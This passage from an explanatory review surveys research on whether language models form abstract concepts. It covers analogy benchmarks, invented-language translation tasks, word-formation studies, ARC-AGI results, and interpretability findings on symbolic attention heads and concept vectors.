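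When given a source, models carry over more than its appearance. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (2026) had people and models generate ideas from assigned sources such as a cactus or a pickle. Raters scored 1,400 ideas on a scale from pure surface transfer to pure structural transfer. People leaned more on how the source looks or feels, and models on its structure and function. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) also found the shared structure of analogous stories in models' internal activity.

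### Searching for a distant source

A model can be asked to find an analogy without being given the source. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), models asked for analogies gave valid ones 53.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for people. But an analogy can be valid without being useful for solving a real problem.

In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness with 1,300 research problems from 26 fields. They looked for published papers that had borrowed an idea from a paper on another topic. One example is the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, a method for generating data that turns a complicated distribution step by step into a simple one. That paper drew on a 1997 physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium state to another. For each problem, Jung and colleagues wrote a short description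 that left out the borrowed idea, then mixed the paper that had supplied the idea with 150 others, many of which looked relevant but did not help.

A random ranking would put the right paper in the top ten about 7% of the time. The best of eleven existing search tools did so 26% of the time, and tools built for scientific literature were among the worst, at 9% and 12%. These tools mostly match similar content, so they can miss a useful paper from a distant subject, much as a student may think of medicine when the useful case is military. The language model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which read the candidates and eliminated them in rounds, put the right paper in the top ten 81% of the time and in first place 58% of the time.

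This is strong evidence that a model can recognise a distant source among candidates. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice one unprompted, since it was given 151 candidates and told to search them. Memory may also have helped, because the borrowing papers date from 2010 to 2025 and the model could have read many of them in training, including the sentences that cite the source. Jung and colleagues also used a language model to decide which papers counted as useful, which might favour another language model. But a human annotator agreed closely with those decisions, so this probably accounts for little of the gap. Testing the model on problems whose solutions appeared after its training would remove the doubt about memory.

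*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) contains 200 puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a rule drawn from something familiar, such as gears, shadows or burning candles. In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and the number of cold cells afterwards equals the number of ice and hot water cells combined. Solvers get no list of candidates, and nobody tells them that the puzzle is about melting. At least six undergraduates attempted each puzzle. Chen and colleagues report that people solved the puzzles reliably and that language models did clearly worse.

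It is unclear how much of that gap comes from noticing the analogy. Some puzzles require recognising the outline of a cat, which is difficult when the grid is given as rows of numbers, and the models did better on such puzzles when they also received a picture. Solvers can also sometimes skip the analogy. One puzzle encodes Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but a solver needs only to see that the purple area stays the same size. Only one of six participants solved it. Chen and colleagues also chose sources that people know well and, where several rules fitted, the rule that people find most natural, which gives people an advantage that has little to do with analogy in general.

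### Holyoak's claim

Keith Holyoak, who ran the radiation experiments with Mary Gick, was also one of the researchers who defended GPT-3's letter-string results. In The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview about his book *The Human Edge*, he says that language models solve new analogy problems about as well as college students, and that AI may develop superhuman forms of intelligence. But he says that no AI has yet produced the "initial analogical spark", meaning that none has noticed, unprompted, that something known could help with a new problem in a way that advances knowledge. His example of a person doing this is a Roman engineer who saw that sound echoes off a barrier much as water waves rebound from a shore, and who proposed a wave theory of sound.

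The interview came before the AI discoveries of 2026, and Holyoak's claim is about what AI had done by then, not what it can ever do. It also sets a much higher standard than the laboratory tests. A student who connects the fortress with the tumour has noticed a similarity but has not advanced knowledge. Holyoak compares AI with the best that people have achieved, and very few people have done anything of the kind, so the low rates among students are not evidence against his claim.

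A single clear case would refute him. The model would have to be given the problem without being told the source, a shortlist of sources or which field to try. Someone else could still choose the problem, as happened with Gick and Holyoak's students. The connection could not already have been published, because the model might then have retrieved it. The record of the model's work would also have to show that the model used the comparison to find the solution, since anyone can add an analogy to a finished proof to help readers.

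The result must also be new and survive a check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason: models cover so many fields that they can produce attractive connections between almost any two concepts, but the strongest analogies lead to new consequences that researchers can test. Who selects the analogy also matters, because if a model proposed a thousand and a mathematician picked the one worth pursuing, the mathematician would be largely responsible for noticing the connection. One candidate is AI's 2026 result on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

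## Can models learn and apply rules they have not met before?

An analogy starts from a case the solver already knows. Other tasks have no such case, only a new rule that the solver either reads in the instructions or has to work out. A model that could only adapt familiar text should do badly at these tasks, especially when the rule requires text unlike anything in its training.

### Languages described but never shown

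Zimmerman and colleagues tested the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis by describing invented languages to models and asking the models to use them. The rules require text that would be very improbable in ordinary writing, so following familiar word sequences tends to produce wrong answers. The prompts contain no finished output to copy. They also avoided tasks that depend on counting, because counting had made the letter-string results hard to interpret.

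The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3-32B, the last both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Llama 3 was a base model, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Each of the five configurations produced 50 separate outputs per rule.

One family of tasks tests whether models merely echo unusual text from the prompt. The prompt lists pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. In one condition, the model must ignore them and write an ordinary English story. In another, it must write a story in a new language built from the pairs. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the first condition and 56.6% in the second, so seeing the pairs was not enough to make it use them. But the measure doesn't depend on the story's meaning, so a random string of listed pairs would also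 score well.

A second family adds an irrelevant verb to every clause and marks it with -qw, as in "The farmer opened bakedqw the gate." One version of the prompt also requires the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, whereas neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related. In all five configurations, the paired verbs were less similar with this requirement. The models varied in how reliably they added -qw.

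The translation tasks have answer keys, so they provide the clearest evidence. One of them describes two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Subject, object, verb | Subject, verb, object |
| Past tense | -qw | -jx |
| Present tense | -jx | -kz |
| Future tense | -kz | -qw |
| Pronouns | None | vf (he), px (she), zd (they) |
| Relatives | No general rule given | Pronoun, then "before", then the person |

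In the prompt, the language B word for John's grandfather is vfmqimqiJohn, or "he-before-before-John". The prompt then gives two sentences in language A, "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw." They mean that Mary spoke to her mother and her mother smiled. The model has to translate them into language B, which uses the same verb roots.

The word for a grandfather has two "befores" because he is two generations back, so the word for a mother has one, along with the pronoun for "she". Mary's mother is therefore pxmqiMary. The verb moves in front of the object, and its ending changes from -qw to -jx for the past tense. The answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." A model that copied the -qw ending from the original would have written that Mary will speak to her mother.

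Most pieces of that answer appear in the prompt. A harder task removes this help. Its prompt spells out the symbols in words ("eight" means cat), but the answer must be in digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-. Here 354 is "her" (pronoun, female, possessive), 756 is "mother's" (parent, female, possessive), 8 is "cat" and 95! is "was happy" (be, past, positive feeling). Zeros separate the words and a hyphen ends the sentence. The digit 5 means "female" after a pronoun or parent but "past" after a verb.

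| Model | Rare pairs, ordinary story | Rare pairs, invented language | Translation into letters | Translation into digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The percentages are medians. For Llama and for Qwen without thinking, they come from outputs from which the researchers did not remove stray text. The translation scores average exact matches and similarity to the answer key, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen with thinking only occasionally matched a key exactly, but its median similarity to the key on the digit task was 0.65. GPT-4o had the next highest, at 0.06.

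On the letter task, all five configurations came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model could do this by copying the original sentence, which shares "Mary" and the verb roots with the answer. The exact matches and Qwen's results with digits are much harder to explain by copying.

Zimmerman and colleagues also tested a predictor that does rely on surface statistics. It finds the longest ending of a prompt that also occurs in a text collection, then predicts the token that most often follows it there. They gave it 12 translation prompts, some with part of the answer filled in, and ran it on eight collections. Its top prediction was part of the correct continuation for only one prompt, and even then it did not match the first three characters.

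They conclude that some outputs require the model to represent what the instructions mean, and that this refutes the strong hypothesis. The low average scores don't undermine this conclusion, because it needs only some clear successes. The researchers do not claim that models understand language as people do, or that models reason. The study had no human comparison group. Most of the models tested were well behind the best ones of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

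Writing in rare letter pairs has one main requirement, yet it was harder for most models than the double-verb tasks, which have two or three but leave most of the English unchanged. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models have trouble expressing a familiar function in an unfamiliar form. This explanation is tentative because there were only five configurations and each family had a different measure.

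### Is following instructions just another pattern?

A sceptic can reply that training text, such as grammar exercises, codes and puzzle books, is full of instructions followed by examples of how to carry them out. Developers add many more such examples when they train a model to be an assistant. On this view, the model has already learned to follow instructions in training, even though the invented languages are new to it.

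Zimmerman and colleagues answer that following a sufficiently new instruction requires some representation of its content, so following instructions and abstraction are not rival explanations. In the case of the tense endings, a model could have learned roughly this pattern from grammar exercises: if the prompt assigns the ending *s* to the meaning *m*, write *s* wherever the sentence expresses *m*. This pattern has to work for any ending and any meaning. Statistics about which words occur together cannot supply it, because -jx has never marked the past tense before. Anyone who explains the results by such a general pattern has already abandoned the strong hypothesis.

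Still, the models may have used a familiar method to apply a new rule, and nothing in the study shows that they invented that method. Llama's weak results fit this explanation, since it was the only model not trained to follow instructions. But Llama also differed from the others in age and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

### Rule or stored example?

A model may produce output that fits an unstated rule without having learned the rule. A child who says "selfishness" might know that adjectives ending in -ish take -ness, or might be forming the word by analogy with "foolishness" and "childishness". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for cases where these two explanations predict different words.

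One study used English nouns formed by adding -ity or -ness to adjectives. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity, and those ending in -ish take -ness, so applying a rule and comparing with similar words give the same answer. Some adjectives ending in -ive and -ous take -ity and others take -ness, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness", and the two methods often give different answers for these adjectives.

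The researchers built a program for each method and gave both programs the relevant words from the training text of GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public. The rule-based program finds general patterns and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other program stores every word. To choose an ending for a new adjective, it adds up the adjective's similarity to all the stored words that take each ending, then picks the ending with the higher total. One version multiplies each word's similarity by the number of times the word occurs in the text, and the other counts each word once. Hofmann and colleagues call this method "analogical", but it depends on similarity between words rather than on the shared relations that define analogy in Gentner's sense.

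The methods make different predictions for the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule-based program applies a rule that words ending in -tive take -ity, so it predicts "pepulativity". The program that weights stored words by frequency predicts "pepulativeness", because "pepulative" is especially similar to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also predicted "pepulativeness".

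For each ending, Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 made-up adjectives with 12 different prompts. The table shows the share of GPT-J's choices that each program predicted. For the rule-based program, each row gives the result of the better of two versions.

| Adjective ending | Rules | Similar words, each counted once | Similar words, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
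| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The method based on similarity weighted by frequency did best where the methods disagreed, but not by much. Its lead over the better rule-based version was not statistically significant for -ive, and it failed to predict about three in ten choices in both variable groups.

A second test used real words. If GPT-J made "selfishness" by rule, its confidence should not depend on how often it had seen that noun. But for every ending, including the most regular ones, GPT-J preferred the noun found in its training text more strongly when that noun was common there. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J used stored words throughout and did not apply a rule to any group of adjectives. The frequency effect is good evidence that stored words contribute, but weaker evidence that rules contribute nothing,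 because a system that combined a rule with memories of common words would also be more confident about the common ones.

People also generalise from stored words, which is how earlier research explains their choices between -ity and -ness. But they weigh the words differently from the models. When 22 English speakers judged the made-up adjectives, the program that counted each similar word once predicted their majority choices best, at 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on only 44% and 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Both GPT-J and GPT-4 gave too much weight to how often a word appears, which people seem to ignore.

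These results are compatible with those from the invented languages. GPT-J had to choose an ending without instructions. A model may follow familiar examples in that situation yet apply an explicit rule when a prompt supplies one.

### From graphs and code to plain language

A model can also learn a procedure during training and then be given the same problem in a different form. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied this with planning problems in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* Suppose rice takes 20 minutes to boil, while vegetables take 5 minutes to chop and then 10 to fry. Serving takes 2 minutes once everything is ready. With enough cooks, dinner takes 22 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

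Lin and colleagues wrote such problems in three forms. The first describes the steps in plain language. The second is a graph, written as a list of which numbered steps lead to which and how long each takes. The third gives a Python function that finds the longest chain, along with its input, and asks for the output. All three have the same structure and can be solved by the same method.

The researchers used four methods to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,364 problems in one form, then tested them on 225 problems in each form. The gains were largely limited to the form the models had practised, and training on graphs or code did not reliably help with plain language. Larger models showed the same pattern, as did models from the Llama and OLMo families.

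The smallest Qwen model did better on plain-language problems when it trained on graphs first. It practised on graphs for 40 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then on plain language for another 40, and solved 78.2% of the plain-language problems. After 80 steps on plain language alone, it solved 69.8%, and with the two stages reversed, it solved 43.1%. The graph stage must have taught the model something useful beyond graphs, since it helped more than the same amount of extra practice in plain language, but the model needed further training before it could use what it had learned.

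The small model's 78.2% equalled the score of GPT-4o without special training. But when Lin and colleagues reworded the problems in African American English, the small model's score fell to 57.3% and GPT-4o's only to 72.4%, so the small model still depended more on wording. Results from other subjects were mixed. Training on code and then on plain-language mathematics raised the score on physics problems to 23.0%, from 13.5% with plain-language mathematics alone. When the training problems were about physics, training on code first made almost no difference to the physics score.

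Lin and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, can carry a structure across representations after very little exposure. The radiation experiments qualify this claim, since most students who knew the general's story did not use it until they received a hint. Lin and colleagues also left out larger models because those already did reasonably well on the task without more training. Their results therefore show that training in one form does not reliably teach small models a general procedure, but they do not show that the best models lack one.

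### Working out a rule that nobody states

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which require the solver to discover the rule. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, each pair might show a broken outline and then the same outline with the gap filled in yellow. The puzzles in the second version are harder, but each was solved by at least two human testers within two attempts.

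Scores on both versions have risen quickly. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Competition systems must run offline on puzzles their developers have not seen.

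*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which searches for a rule by writing programs. Several copies of an open Qwen model write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, then another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices together, so the score reflects the whole system, not just the language model.

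ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules, list of objects or goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to act, observe what changes and work out what counts as winning. The score compares the number of the player's actions with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

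The best verified model scored 0.51% on the hidden games in March and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the second set-up.

The set-ups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had completed more than the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. Some of the early failures therefore happened because the model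 lost track of what it had already worked out. People keep their memories from one move to the next, so the second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who failed do not lower the standard. People can solve all of the games, though each person did not necessarily solve every game they tried. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

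These results partly answer the objection about instructions, because no prompt told Astra the rules. It found them with fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded. The test games were hidden, so Astra is unlikely to have remembered their solutions, although it may have practised on similar games in training. Its method of guessing a rule and testing it is also common in scientific and technical writing. The evidence most strongly supports the claim that Astra can learn a new rule with a general method it already had.

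The games are also much tidier than most situations in which people discover rules, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize describes the result as progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a coloured mechanism, and used it to record positions, rules and plans. The notes show which rules Astra was working with, but not how the network represents a rule internally.

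## What do the internal workings of models show about concepts?

To find out how a network represents a rule, researchers have to examine its internal activity, which requires access to the model's parameters. Most therefore study open models such as Llama and Qwen, and the versions in the studies below are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

As a model processes a text, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. Each of the network's layers adds to these vectors. Much of what they add comes from attention heads. A head compares the token at one position with earlier tokens and brings over information from those that match best. The vector at the last position determines the next token. Llama-3.1 70B, which appears in several of these studies, has 80 layers with 64 heads in each.

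### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A probe is a small program trained to detect a particular property of a text from these vectors. Researchers run the model on many texts, some with the property and some without it, and record the vectors. They train the probe on some of the vectors to tell the two groups apart, usually with a simple weighted sum of the numbers in each vector, and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property, but the model may never use that information. For example, a probe might detect that an arithmetic problem is written in French, although the answer would be the same in any language.

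An intervention changes a model's internal activity to see how the output changes. In activation patching, researchers save the vectors from one place in the network while the model runs on one prompt, then insert them at the same place while it runs on another. They can also switch a head off, or add a vector that pushes the model towards a concept (steering). If the activity represents a relation that the model uses, changing it should alter the answer in a way the researchers can predict. If the model doesn't use it, the answer should stay the same. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a representation, while a probe can show only that the information is present. Interventions can mislead too, because an inserted vector may carry other information along with the relation, so a good test needs carefully matched prompts.

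### From words to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used interventions to trace how models continue a pattern of tokens. In one problem, the examples are "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the model has to complete "ks ixe". Both examples follow the pattern A B A, so the answer is "ks". Other problems follow A B B. The tokens are random, so nothing in the training text suggests that "ks" should follow "ixe". With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of the problems.

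Yang and colleagues identified three stages in the model's processing:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn items into variables. At the second "iac", a head compares the item with the two before it and finds that it matches the first. The head passes on mainly the position of the match, not the item itself, so its output stands for A and is much the same for "ptest". In an A B B example, the third item matches the second, and the output stands for B.
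2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" apply the pattern to the variables. At the end of the prompt, they take information from the last item of each completed example. Both of those items carry the variable A, so the heads predict A for the unfinished example.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" turn the variable back into a token. They use A to find the item with that role in the unfinished example, which is "ks", and pass it on as the answer.

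The main causal test used pairs of prompts in which the same token has different roles. The first prompt is the one above. The second swaps the first two items of every example, so "iac ilege iac" becomes "ilege iac iac" and the unfinished example reads "ixe ks". The pattern is then A B B, and the answer is still "ks". If the heads carry the answer, patching their activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If they carry a variable, the patch should replace A with B, and the model should answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

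Yang and colleagues measured the effect with this score:

s = [f\*(ixe) − f\*(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

Here f is the raw score the model gives a token without the patch, and f\* is its score with the patch. A positive s means the patch moved the model towards "ixe". The patch had this effect in early layers at the last item of each completed example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Another test kept the pattern but swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example. This time the patch carried over the token itself and worked in later layers, as the account of retrieval heads predicts.

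The researchers also switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

Models also have ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The strong stochastic parrot hypothesis allows for surface patterns like this. But a head's score as an ordinary induction head was almost unrelated to its score as a symbolic one (a correlation of 0.11). The symbolic heads work with roles that the tokens have only in this prompt, so word co-occurrence statistics cannot supply them. This is some of the most direct evidence against the strong hypothesis.

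The heads' output still contains some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. But a probe that learned to tell A B A from A B B with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with a completely different set. Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on 12 other open models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had the three kinds of head in the same order. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of the first kind. The three stages also appeared in letter-string problems and in analogies between words, though some of the heads were different.

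The mechanism can be present before a model answers accurately. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports finding it in three model families when the prompt contained too few examples for high accuracy. With one example, patching in activity from a prompt with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Another version of the same work, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, reports that patches from the middle stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common.

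The task is very simple because the only relation in A B A is sameness, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. The analogy between water and electricity, by contrast, involves several connected relations, which the model would have to supply from what it has learned.

### Concepts across languages and formats

A relation such as "opposite" is a better test of whether models have general concepts, because it applies to many words in every language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" activity with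 "synonym" activity from an English prompt, the model produced synonyms in French and Chinese as well. This suggests that the model uses the same representation of the relation in all three languages.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar evidence from individual neurons. The share of neurons that respond to several languages has grown over successive generations of models, and deactivating them does more damage than deactivating neurons that respond to only one.

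Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, set a stricter test. They count a representation as abstract if it stays the same under any change to the prompt's language or format that preserves the concept. They gave two Llama models examples of a relation, such as the opposites "big" and "small", as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They then looked for attention heads whose output was similar whenever two prompts shared a relation. They added the outputs of the best three heads to get a concept vector for the relation.

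The concept vectors nearly met the definition. For prompts with the same relation, their average similarity was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model's answer was marked wrong. In those cases the model had not always failed to use the relation, because a word can have several opposites and the scoring accepted only one.

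Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, then tested whether these vectors drive the model's answers. Across seven relations and four models, they compared the vectors with function vectors, which sum the outputs of the heads that most affect the answer in patching tests. In the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French. One prompt ended with "salty", which Llama-3.1 70B would normally have translated. The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for "opposite".

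| Source of the vector | Concept vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +49 | "sweet", +56 |
| Open questions in French | "sweet", +54 | "su", the start of a French word, +31 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | "sweet", +35 | an opening bracket, +53 |

The concept vector had the same effect whichever format it came from. The function vector was slightly stronger when the formats matched, but it also carried over features of its source, such as the French language or the bracket that begins a multiple-choice answer.

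The two kinds of vector come mostly from different heads. In each of the four models, at most four heads were in the top 20 for both kinds. Concept vectors were also poor at getting a model to do a task when the prompt had no examples. In the 2025 study, Llama 70B answered such prompts correctly in 2% of cases with a concept vector added, compared with 58% with a function vector. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models do form abstract representations of relations but mostly answer using more format-specific ones. They suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation for other heads to apply, or may be a backup.

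This finding qualifies the three-stage mechanism, because Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). The heads that contribute most to the answer may therefore work the same way whichever words fill the roles, but still depend on the form of the question.

For "next" and "previous", Opiełka and colleagues found no stable concept vector in the Llama models. The best head scored 0.16 on their measure of abstraction, compared with 0.75 for relations between word meanings. The larger model still named the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98% accuracy, so it must have done this another way. On letter-string problems that required "next", its accuracy fell from 35% with the usual alphabet to 10% with two letters reordered and to zero with ten. This fits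 the finding that GPT-4 had difficulty recognising how two letters were related in a shuffled alphabet. But the method finds only representations that are directions, and a model could represent "next" in a more complicated way. GPT-5.4, which solves nearly all such problems, may also differ internally from Llama.

### Relations that models encode but do not apply

*The Curious Case of Analogies* examines a step between representing a relation and giving the answer. It uses problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The researchers kept only analogies whose facts the model knew, and removed any that it could answer without the first pair. They studied 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

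Information about the people and books was present in both correct and incorrect cases, but information about the relation, "author of", was much scarcer in the incorrect ones. Some failures therefore happened because the model had not identified the relation. Replacing the first pair with one that had led to a correct answer elsewhere corrected 32% to 38% of the models' errors.

For the remaining errors, the researchers patched the activity at the second item, "Jane Austen", into the position of "as". This corrected another 26% to 38%. In those cases the information was available at one position but had not reached the place where it could affect the answer. The researchers contrast this with people, who usually find it harder to discover a relation than to apply it. The percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one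 for each model.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a larger gap in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. They tested whether models could find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons and identify stories that illustrate the same proverb. A score of 1 means that every true match ranks above every false one.

| Task | Llama, read with a probe | Llama, asked directly | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly |
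|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Parallel stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The result for phrases may not show that Llama contained knowledge it could not use, because the probe could have relied on traces of position in the vectors. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a ranking based on distance alone scored 0.98. The direct questions removed that clue by presenting the phrases in random order. On the stories, which are closer to analogy, the probe found nothing that was missing from the model's answers. The patching results in *The Curious Case of Analogies* are therefore much better evidence that models can encode a relation without applying it.

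### Accurate orbits without a law of force

A model can also predict very well without representing the cause of what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems. It received the positions of planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict later positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems outside its training data.

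Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using geometric patterns such as the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained them with laws of motion and a gravitational force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned something like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet at each point. A network that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need few examples to predict the other forces accurately, but this one predicted them poorly. The researchers then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and got a nonsensical law, which differed for each part of the data.

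This method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network learns new tasks, whereas a probe usually reads the network's activity. For a system with distinct states, such as a board game, it checks whether the network makes the same prediction for positions in the same state and usually makes different predictions for positions in different states. Networks trained on the game Othello tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces were, and legal moves were all they had needed to predict.

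The orbit result is strong evidence against the general claim that good prediction requires understanding the underlying causes. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because this network was trained only on orbits and had no other physics to connect them with. Kepler's ellipses are also a compact general pattern, and they predict an orbit without reference to force. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that it persisted with as many as 20 billion training tokens.

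### Do models have a mapping step?

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, hold that language models imitate the results of analogy by internal mechanisms "completely different" from those of people. They compare this with an aeroplane, which flies but does not explain how birds fly. They require a mapping to follow Gentner's theory, which means favouring connected systems of relations and supporting new conclusions about the target. It must also be consistent in two ways:

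- Each element of the source corresponds to at most one element of the target.
- If two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. If "the pump pushes the water" matches "the battery drives the current", then the pump must match the battery and the water must match the current.

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a 1980s program based on Gentner's theory, builds these requirements into its procedure. It proposes matches, discards those that conflict, and combines the rest into an overall mapping. Language models have no programmed step for removing conflicting matches, so their correspondences aren't guaranteed to be consistent. This could help explain why some models, given a misleading story, built coherent arguments on the wrong structure.

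But the three-stage mechanism shows that a network can learn a procedure that nobody built into it. *The Curious Case of Analogies* also reports signs of a mapping between stories. For each word in one story, the researchers found the word in the other with the most similar vector, then counted the pairs in which each word was the other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When models solved a problem correctly, there were more such pairs between the analogous stories than between the first story and a distractor that shared its vocabulary. This difference largely disappeared when the models failed.

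That is weaker than a mapping in Gentner's sense. The count by definition allows each word at most one partner, and it does not measure whether the relations between the words also correspond. The researchers read this activity but did not change it, so the pairs may accompany a correct answer without helping to produce it.

### What this means for the compression argument

Hinton's compression argument is that a model with little space must store what different facts have in common. Li and Webb (2026) offer a way to test part of this argument in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on the A B A and A B B patterns and varied the training data. They then swapped the activity for A and B and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern would give. A high rate means the network uses an abstract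 variable.

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

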